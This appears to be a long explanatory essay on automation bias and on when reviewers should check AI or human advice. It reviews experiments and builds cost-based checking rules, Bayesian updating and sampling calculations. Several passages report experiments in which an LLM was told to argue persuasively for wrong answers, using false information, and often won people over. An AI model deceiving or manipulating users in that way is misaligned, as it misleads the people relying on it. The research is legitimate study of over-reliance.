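The workers' attitude to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who liked AI least missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues think people who like AI are more likely to take its output at face value.

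However, the sceptics also rejected more of the correct values, so part of their advantage came from flagging more values overall. That helps when four out of seven values are wrong. Suppose a sceptic is ten percentage points more likely than an enthusiast to flag any value, right or wrong. Among 70 values with 40 errors, the sceptic catches four more errors and rejects three more correct values. Among 100 values with ten errors, the sceptic catches one more error and rejects nine more correct values. An employer who picks sceptics to check a fairly reliable system could therefore get worse results. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their performance.

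Disagreeing can also be risky for the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Physicians who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers. Because these people may not trust the machine at all, Jovchevski and colleagues don't call this automation bias, but it still lets wrong advice through.

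### Errors that the reviewer can't see

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the kind of error mattered far more than the extra typing or the bonus. Workers caught 82% of the simple slips, such as a mistaken digit, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

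The same weakness made people reject correct advice. The value for BlackBerry, the phone company, was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly.

The workers also spent no longer on tables with errors, averaging 54 seconds when a value was wrong and 55 seconds when it was right. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, many of the missed errors probably weren't automation bias, because the workers didn't know enough to see that anything contradicted the AI.

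*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 of reviewers who knew both the subject and how AI goes wrong. They were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received correct recommendations throughout. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

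Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the other three cases, where it would have been about 29 percentage points.

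The preprint concludes that the errors induced automation bias. That may be right, but the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't distinguish physicians who were misled by the wrong advice from those who would have missed the same diagnoses on their own. It also can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training still did considerably worse when some of the advice was wrong.

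### Explanations that persuade

Reviewers might catch more errors if the machine gave its reasons. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving reasons in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which looks for new solutions to social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 entries on global health. Some screeners saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, others saw the recommendation with a written rationale, and a third group had no AI.

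Screeners without AI agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of entries, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of a later version of the study. Screeners who saw GPT-4's verdicts agreed with it on about 75%, whether or not they also saw its reasons. Seeing only the verdicts brought screeners closer to the four human experts whose decisions served as the benchmark, but adding reasons cancelled the improvement.

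Most of the damage came from rejections. When GPT-4 explained why an entry should fail, screeners were more likely to reject it, even if the four experts wanted to keep it. They also let through fewer entries that the experts would have rejected. Since overall agreement was about the same in both AI groups, the explanations seem to have changed which verdicts screeners followed more than how many they followed.

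The researchers think that people mistake fluent writing for sound reasoning and feel that they understand a decision better than they do. A rejection is also easier to defend than an approval, because it commits nobody to spending money on a bad idea and the reviewer can cite the rationale already provided.

In this experiment, "wrong" means contrary to the judgment of four experts, and nobody knows which of the 48 entries would have succeeded. The researchers also reported different results in an earlier analysis, in which both AI groups outperformed the screeners without AI.

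Other experiments suggest that explanations make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, compared more and less persuasive LLM explanations. They found evidence that explanations increased reliance on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. However persuasive the explanation, accuracy was about the same as when people saw only the AI's prediction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found much the same for written explanations.

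Even explaining why a machine makes mistakes can increase people's trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Telling them why the aid might err made them trust it more.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear counterexample from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right 27.5% of the time if they saw only that answer and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an LLM's explanation. With explanations, they also agreed with correct answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%), so the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI.

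A plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation, so they can follow the argument and find any faulty step. Someone screening a proposal for a rural clinic can't look up whether it will work, and must judge it mostly by how convincing the rationale sounds. If this is right, explanations do the most harm where reviewers are least able to check them.

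### Reviewers who never learn the answer

Reviewers can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out which advice was wrong, but many never find out. For example, a recruiter who rejects an applicant on a program's recommendation doesn't see how that applicant would have done in the job.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth,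 the LLM always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

When the assistant had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% of the students adopted its answer in the fifth. When it had been wrong in all four, 61% still did, so the students had learned something from its errors, but much less than one would hope.

The second experiment, with 128 new students, left out the correct answers. This time 90% gave in to the assistant that had always been right and 89% to the one that had always been wrong.

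Those students had been unsure to begin with, so Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 420 students, to test answers that students were confident in. In the fifth conversation, the assistant now argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among students who received feedback, 67% switched to the wrong answer when the assistant had previously been reliable, and 21% did when it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

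The students partly noticed this. In the second experiment, those with the consistently wrong assistant rated it as wrong more often than those with the reliable one did, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Their suspicion did not make them harder to persuade. The Greek teachers showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour.

Some other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. It persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the effect therefore came from the arguing, not simply from deference to a computer's answer.

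Few office assistants are instructed to mislead their users, and advisers that are wrong every time are rare outside a laboratory. Users are even less likely to notice errors from a real system that is wrong one time in ten than from one that is always wrong. Trust was high from the first conversation in these experiments, so reviewers who receive no feedback are likely to trust the system from the start and continue to do so.

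### Rejecting advice that was right

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise counted as effective if, for example, it credited the student's effort rather than talent. Participants judged 20 responses without help and further sets of 20 with GPT-4's labels, with or without explanations. The researchers made sure that 16 of every 20 labels were right.

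With labels alone, the tutors judged 70.3% of the responses correctly and the online workers 74.2%. Either group would have scored 80% by copying the AI every time. The tutors resisted more of the wrong labels than the online workers did, but they also rejected more of the right ones. In a set of 20 responses, they judged on average about 0.4 more correctly among the four with wrong labels, and about 1.2 fewer among the 16 with right labels.

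Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical or confident in their own expertise. Such confidence would have been unjustified, because without AI the tutors scored 69.6% and the online workers 71.4%, which is no real difference. The "experienced" tutors were also young, with an average age of 22.

The tutors did not ignore the machine entirely, since its correct labels still helped them. They were wrong on 20.6% of the responses the AI labelled correctly, compared with 25.1% of such responses when they had no AI. Correct labels helped the online workers more, reducing their errors from 22.3% to 13.4%.

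Over-reliance explains only part of the errors reviewers made when the label was wrong. The tutors got 66.0% of these responses wrong, but they got 51.6% of such responses wrong even without a label, because the responses were hard. The wrong labels added about 14 percentage points to the error rate for the tutors and 22 for the online workers.

Written reasons again made people more likely to accept labels. When they saw reasons, the two groups combined rejected fewer correct labels and followed more wrong ones. The tutors took about 10 seconds per response with reasons and 6 without, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

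Expertise doesn't always make reviewers less susceptible to machine errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy on mammograms at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not reported.

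### Whether a colleague's error would get through as well

Disagreeing takes effort whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. Beck and colleagues took their framework from research on people who check how others have classified survey answers. Their finding about the extra typing also matches an older finding that survey respondents change their answers to avoid follow-up questions. A reviewer who doesn't know how to count emissions from purchased electricity will miss a mistake in that count from either source. A junior doctor may find it as risky to overrule a consultant as to overrule a program.

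The effect of a label does, by definition, depend on whether it names a machine. Klingbeil and colleagues' participants followed an AI's advice against their own judgment but did not do the same for an expert's. The experiments on relabelled advice show that an AI label can also make people less likely to follow advice. Attitudes to AI presumably matter only for advice from AI, but Beck and colleagues did not test whether the participants who were sceptical of AI were just as suspicious of people. They could find out by rerunning the task with "according to the AI" replaced by "according to a colleague" on half of the screens.

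Persuasion is harder to classify as a problem specific to machine advice, because people argue too. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, online participants talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant, and the instructions referred to both only as "an advisor". When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

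Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI. Those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, and the ones who thought they were talking to an AI did not give in significantly more or less often than the others. This suggests that people gave in more because of the quality or quantity of the arguments than because of any respect for machines. But the human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned at random, and an experienced radiologist defending a diagnosis would surely be more persuasive.

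The human advisers were much less convincing when they were wrong. In the last conversation, they persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. When they also disbelieved the false answer, they succeeded only 26% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% for true answers and 63% for false ones. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap is narrower for GPT-5. If it is, reviewers lose a warning that they get from colleagues, who tend to argue badly for things they don't believe.

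Participants in this experiment always received feedback, so they could see an adviser's errors, and they held these against GPT-5 far more clearly than against human advisers. Participants sided with GPT-5 in 90% of the final disagreements when it had been right four times, but in 55% when it had been right only twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant.

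## How much checking does a piece of advice deserve?

A reviewer can do the job well and still let a wrong recommendation through, because checking takes time and can also lead to rejecting good advice. Reviewers can work out when a check is worth the time and that risk without knowing whether a person or a machine gave the advice.

Physicians face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The physician should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it falls between them.

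### A rule for one piece of advice

A buyer for a furniture maker is advised to order oak from a new sawmill, which charges €1,000 less than the usual one. If the oak is badly dried, it will warp and the firm will lose €20,000. The buyer can have a sample tested for €150. The test catches 60% of bad loads, but it also fails 10% of good ones, in which case the firm buys from the usual sawmill and pays €1,000 more than it needed to.

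If the buyer follows the recommendation without a test, the average loss is p × L, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong and L is the loss from following wrong advice. If the buyer tests first, the firm pays c, the cost of the check. It still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the bad loads that the test misses, where d is the chance that the check catches an error. It also loses (1 − p) × f × B on the good loads that the test fails, where f is the chance that the check rejects sound advice and B is the loss from doing so. Comparing the two totals shows that the check pays when:

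p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is what the check costs, including its false alarms.

Suppose 5% of such recommendations are wrong. The left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × €20,000, or €600. The right side is €150 + 0.95 × 0.1 × €1,000, or €245, so the buyer should test. If only 1% are wrong, the left side falls to €120 and the right side rises to €249, so the buyer should order the oak without a test. The two sides are equal when p is about 2.1%.

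The buyer can also ignore the recommendation and order from the usual sawmill, which wastes €1,000 whenever the advice was right. The average losses are:

| Chance the advice is wrong | Accept without a test | Test first | Reject without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €200 | €329 | €990 |
| 5% | €1,000 | €645 | €950 |
| 10% | €2,000 | €1,040 | €900 |

With these figures, testing is the cheapest option when p is between about 2.1% and 8.4%. Above that range, the advice is too unreliable to be worth paying to test. These limits are the buyer's equivalent of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds.

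The rule has no term for the source of the advice. If a colleague and a purchasing program are wrong equally often, and their errors are equally costly and equally easy to catch, the buyer should test their recommendations equally often. In practice p and d often differ between people and machines, which is why the source matters. The rule determines only how much effort to spend on checking, and the oak must meet the same drying standard whoever recommended it.

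### When a check misses too much

At p = 5%, the oak test has to catch about a quarter of bad loads to be worth doing. If it caught only 10%, it would save the firm €100 on average but cost €245. The firm would still lose €1,000 on average by accepting the oak untested, so the buyer has good reason to look for another test.

A buyer who repeats a poor test because it is familiar may miss the same bad loads again. Suppose the laboratory measures moisture at the surface, and the bad loads it misses are dry outside and wet inside. A second surface test would miss them too, cost another €150 and perhaps fail some more good oak.

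A different test might help. After a load passes the original test, the chance that it is bad falls from 5% to about 2.3%. Suppose the buyer can then have a board sawn open, at the same price and with the same accuracy, even for bad loads that the first test missed. This second test would prevent an average loss of €274 and cost €248, so it would be barely worth paying for.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar calculation to model workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In one version of the model, the chance of catching an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent checking and α is the worker's skill at finding errors. The gains shrink as effort rises. If the first hour catches 60% of errors, the second catches another 24% and the third less than 10%. Each extra bit of checking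 can also be more demanding than the last, because the worker starts with obvious mistakes and ends by redoing calculations or consulting a specialist.

This curve suits errors that a patient reviewer will eventually find, such as a wrong digit in a long table, but not errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise. The online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures missed most of the errors that depended on the reporting rules. A second look probably wouldn't have helped them much, but someone who knew the rules might have caught most of those errors in a minute.

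When Huang and colleagues' workers find an error, they have to redo the task, which takes time and may fail again. The oak example leaves this out. If a reviewer can spot a bad translation but can't produce a better one, catching the error saves less than the full loss L.

### When the source stops mattering

A reviewer often knows something about a source's record before reading its advice. Bayes' rule shows how to combine that record with the result of a check. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

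odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the result is if the advice is right than if it is wrong.

Suppose a software project receives reports of security faults through two channels, and 5% of reports from the first are valid, compared with 15% from the second. Many reports include a reproducer, which is code or a set of steps that triggers the reported fault. Suppose also that when the project's maintainers run a reproducer on their own machine, they are 100 times more likely to see the fault if the report is valid than if it is invalid.

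For the first channel, the odds start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 100 gives 5.3, a probability of about 84%. For the second, the odds start at 15 to 85, or about 0.176, and multiplying by 100 gives 17.6, a probability of about 95%. The two channels' reports initially differed threefold in reliability, but their probabilities are now similar.

Counting reports gives the same answer. Suppose the test succeeds for 90% of valid reports and 0.9% of invalid ones. Out of 10,000 reports from the first channel, it succeeds for 450 of the 500 valid ones and about 86 of the 9,500 invalid ones. So about 84% of the 536 reports for which the test succeeds are valid.

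The source always has some effect on the estimate, because the odds that a report is valid remain about 3.4 times as high for the second channel as for the first. Whether this difference matters depends on how sure the maintainers need to be before they act. If they start work on a fix whenever a report is more likely valid than not, they will act on both reports. If they wake a colleague at night only when they are 90% sure, they will do so only for the report from the second channel.

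By the same reasoning, a test can be pointless. A text from the National Academies Press describes a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A physician who would treat the patient at either probability has no diagnostic reason to order the test.

The source matters more when the other evidence is weak. Suppose a report is well written, and valid reports are three times as likely to be well written as invalid ones. The probability that the report is valid rises to about 14% if it came through the first channel and 35% if it came through the second, so the maintainers still have good reason to consider the channel. The source also matters when they decide what to read first, before any testing. If each test takes half an hour, they spend ten hours testing for every valid report in the first channel and a little over three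 in the second.

All of this assumes that the factor of 100 holds for both channels. It would be lower for a source that often sends reproducers that only appear to work, for example because they trigger a harmless crash unrelated to the reported fault.

### Second opinions that share mistakes

A buyer who doubts a recommendation may ask another person or program for a second opinion. Agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence that the recommendation is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

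If two judges each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and both are right in 81%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and about 1.2% of those agreements are wrong.

Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. With an error rate of e and a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is:

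e² + r × e × (1 − e)

The chance that both are wrong is then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Both are right in 85.5% of cases, so they agree in 91%, and about 6% of those agreements are wrong. They agree more often than the independent judges, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

The correlation lowers d in the checking rule. An independent second judge would disagree with 90% of the first judge's errors, but a correlated one disagrees with only 45%. The correlated judge also objects to fewer right answers, 5% instead of 10%, but this makes up for little of the loss when a missed error does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm.

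*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

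Models from the same company shared more errors, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and other features.

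Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option looks much more plausible than the others, people will choose it too. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people. But a reviewer who wants a second opinion has the same problem whatever causes the agreement.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models.

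Later models show the same problem in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. That comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because users learn which model is best only after someone has marked the test. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which model to believe.

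Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts instead and gave three older models from different companies 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. However, Spiro's measure of error, the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), inflates the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would make the same error each time, giving a correlation of 1, even if they had never consulted the same source. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models share three to five times as much error as people do.

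Spiro also found that the models' errors across five subject areas had a similar pattern to those in human forecasts made before ChatGPT. Five areas are too few to establish much, but models trained on human writing could plausibly have picked up human mistakes. If so, a colleague could miss the same error as the program. The buyer would learn more by phoning one of the sawmill's customers than by asking any person or program that has read only the sawmill's website.

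### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Even when a second opinion contains useful information, the reviewer has to combine it properly with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 radiologists did this with chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI had seen only the X-ray. The researchers judged everyone against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

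The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates closed 18% of the usual gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, and the AI's estimates contained useful information for them, but they did not benefit from combining the two.

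Radiologists did better with the AI's estimate when it strongly indicated that an abnormality was absent, but worse when the estimate was intermediate. These gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing more evidence would not make someone less accurate if they combined it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake.

In one study, radiologists gave estimates for the same patient with and without an AI. In the best-fitting model, they gave a weight of 0.88 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's, where 1 is full weight. At that weight, an AI estimate strong enough by itself to multiply the odds of disease by ten would multiply the radiologists' estimate of the odds by about 1.8.

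The radiologists did worse because they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. They also gave the estimate too little weight, but that alone could not have made them worse, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's estimate should make the radiologist less confident, because the AI would probably have given a higher figure if the shadow were as worrying as the radiologist thinks. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent evidence will instead become more confident, because 30% is three times the average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this mistake would push radiologists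 in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

They then worked out who should read which X-ray, given how the radiologists had behaved. Most cases were best left to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. For one common finding, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without the AI, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough. This differs from the usual arrangement, in which the machine makes a suggestion and a person approves it.

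The experiment did not include a colleague's opinion, so it doesn't show that radiologists use advice from people any better. They might also count the same shadow twice when the second opinion comes from another radiologist. The AI was an image classifier that gave only a probability, and Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion may not apply to generative AI. Accuracy here means agreement with the five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

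### Checking a sample

Someone who receives hundreds of similar recommendations can check a random sample instead of deciding about each one. The chance of finding at least one faulty item is:

1 − (1 − share of items with the fault)^(number of items checked)

If 5% of items have a fault, the chance that 59 random items are all sound is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So checking 59 items gives a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, if the reviewer always recognises it. A reviewer who notices the fault only 60% of the time needs to check 99 items for the same chance.

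Sampling works much less well for rare errors. If a fault occurs in one item in 1,000, a sample of 59 has only about a 6% chance of including it. A firm that finds nothing wrong in that sample therefore learns almost nothing about the rare fault, though it learns a good deal about one that occurs 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of including the rare fault, the reviewer would need to check 2,995 items. Yet a rare fault can matter as much as a common one. If the rare fault costs €1 million each time, it causes an average loss of €1,000 per item, the same as a €20,000 fault that occurs 5% of the time.

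The checking rule gives a very different result for the rare fault. With p = 0.1% and L = €1 million, the oak buyer's test would cost €250 and prevent an average loss of €600, so it would be worth testing every item that could cause such a loss. A textbook chapter, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, says that only full inspection can assure a company that every item meets the standard. Even full inspection can do this only if the check never misses a fault, and few human reviewers are that reliable.

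Manufacturers have argued for decades about whether sampling is worthwhile. According to Baudin (2017), the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming called it a waste of money and proposed a tipping point based on costs, below which a company should inspect nothing and above which it should inspect everything. The checking rule gives the same kind of answer for a perfect inspection (d = 1, f = 0), because the rule then reduces to p > c/L.

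An example in Brown and Rutemiller's *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (1974) supports Deming more than they seem to notice. A factory makes items of which 4% are defective. A defect costs $10 if an inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later. Brown and Rutemiller calculate that inspecting everything costs $1.60 per item in total, while sampling costs $1.36. But with no inspection, the factory would lose 4% of $30, or $1.20 per item, which is cheaper than either.

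That holds only if the defect rate stays at 4%. Brown and Rutemiller say the purpose of sampling is to guard against a sudden rise. If the rate never changes, batches fail inspection only by chance and are no worse than those that pass. Sampling advice is therefore most useful for noticing change, such as a program making more mistakes after an update.

The military standard also adjusts the amount of checking to the supplier's record. Inspectors may take smaller samples after ten accepted batches in a row, if certain other conditions are met. They must apply stricter limits when two of the last five batches have failed, and can return to normal after five consecutive passes. If the strict limits are still in force after ten batches, sampling has to stop until someone deals with the problem. An employer could use similar rules for advice from people or software, although it would need to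 find out whether each piece of advice was right.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers rarely know p. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that one generally has to estimate an AI's error rates from cases that have both the AI's report and a human-verified answer. The buyer therefore has to check some recommendations to learn whether checking is worthwhile. If the buyer found no errors in 59 of them, the error rate could still be almost 5%, which is high enough to make testing worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 2.1%, the buyer would need to find no errors in 144 recommendations, using a perfect check.

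The rule also treats d and f as fixed, but reviewers can be more or less strict. Mungan makes this objection to the medical threshold models in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads physicians to test too little.

The oak buyer could make the same mistake. At p = 2%, the original test prevents an average loss of €240 and costs €248, so it seems not worth doing. If the laboratory failed only the most suspicious samples, it might catch 55% of bad loads instead of 60% and fail 3% of good ones instead of 10%. This more lenient test would prevent an average loss of €220 and cost €179, so it would be worth doing.

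Because of fatigue, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the morning may catch only 20% by late afternoon. At that rate, a check like the buyer's is no longer worth making, even when 5% of the advice is wrong. Each check also uses time and attention that the reviewer could have spent on another. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a reader of AI-generated content who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and a limited budget of effort. It models how people might behave, so an employer can't use it to work out how quickly real reviewers tire. Still, the idea of a budget helps in choosing what to check. If 30 checks are worth making under the rule but a reviewer has time for only ten, the reviewer should start with those that save the most per minute.

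Reviewers and their employers may also disagree about L. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers weigh their own gains and losses rather than the institution's. Suppose the oak buyer feels only a tenth of the firm's losses but does all the work of arranging the test, which they dislike as much as losing €150. The test then prevents a loss of €60 for the buyer but costs them the equivalent of about €160. The firm wants the test, but it is sensible for the buyer to skip it, even if they don't place too much trust in whoever made the recommendation.

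Finally, p can depend on the checking. An adviser who gains from bad advice will give it where nobody checks. If the buyer never tests loads worth less than €5,000, a dishonest broker will sell bad oak in loads below that value.

Random checks can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the broker earns €500 for each bad load that gets through and loses €4,500 in future commission if the buyer catches one. Cheating then loses money on average if the chance of being caught is above 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 10%. Since the test catches 60% of bad loads, the buyer has to test slightly more than one load in six, chosen at random. The broker's record may then become so good that the rule no longer favours testing, but if the buyer stops, cheating becomes profitable again.

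## When is it justified to check AI advice differently?

People who want to check AI advice and human advice differently usually believe that the two differ in something that affects how much checking is needed, such as how often the advice is wrong. They disagree about which is riskier.

### Four answers

In his 1960 lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that asking where a claim came from is usually the wrong question, and that people should welcome claims from any source and judge each claim by testing it. A recruiter who took this advice would compare each verdict with the résumé, regardless of whether the verdict came from Ms Schmid or AI-Hire. She would be less likely to dismiss a good verdict, or forgive a bad one, because of who gave it.

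But Popper made an exception for history, where people generally can't inspect the facts and have to examine the sources instead. A recruiter with one hour to check 200 verdicts has a similar problem. She can open only a few of the résumés, and the source of each verdict is one of the few things that can help her choose which ones.

Philosophers such as Magnus (2025) make the case for checking machines more strictly. *On trusting chatbots* goes through five ways people decide whether to believe an unfamiliar source, and argues that chatbots undermine most of them. One is calibration, which means testing a source on things you already know and, if it does well, believing it on things you don't. ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science. But when asked about a related, obscure idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it once credited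 the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A philosopher who could explain inductive risk would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust a chatbot unless they can explain why. His examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT couldn't look up the court cases it cited. Many chatbots can now search for and open sources, so a reviewer can't use his examples to estimate how often a current system is wrong. His point about calibration is harder to dismiss, because a chatbot with a search tool may still do well on one topic and badly on the next.

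Some kinds of advice need closer checking when they come from a person. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as who would break parole, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all the studies. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

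A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a parole officer's answer may change when the officer is tired. So a loan officer who wants to overrule the bank's formula, when that formula has a good record, should have to justify the change. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts can find too many such exceptions. The professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' experiments discounted algorithmic advice and were less accurate as a result.

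Meehl's formulas are well regarded because they predicted the same kind of outcome many times and researchers could check the results. A chatbot's opinion on an unusual contract also comes from a machine, but it has no such record. The image classifier that beat most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study is more like the formulas in this respect.

A reviewer can also judge the particular adviser, regardless of whether it is a human or an AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Novices can check some track records themselves. For example, someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right.

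A second model's agreement is weak evidence that AI advice is right, because both models may make the same mistakes. A good argument is also weak evidence, because a language model can argue well for a false answer. A track record on the task at hand is better evidence for both AI and human advisers. If Ms Schmid is right about 95% of engineers and 80% of accountants, the recruiter should check her advice on accountants more closely.

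Of the four positions, this one fits the checking rule best, because it directly estimates how often the advice is wrong. But reviewers need to know the right answers to make that estimate, and many never learn them. An average can also hide the kinds of cases in which a source is less reliable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case.

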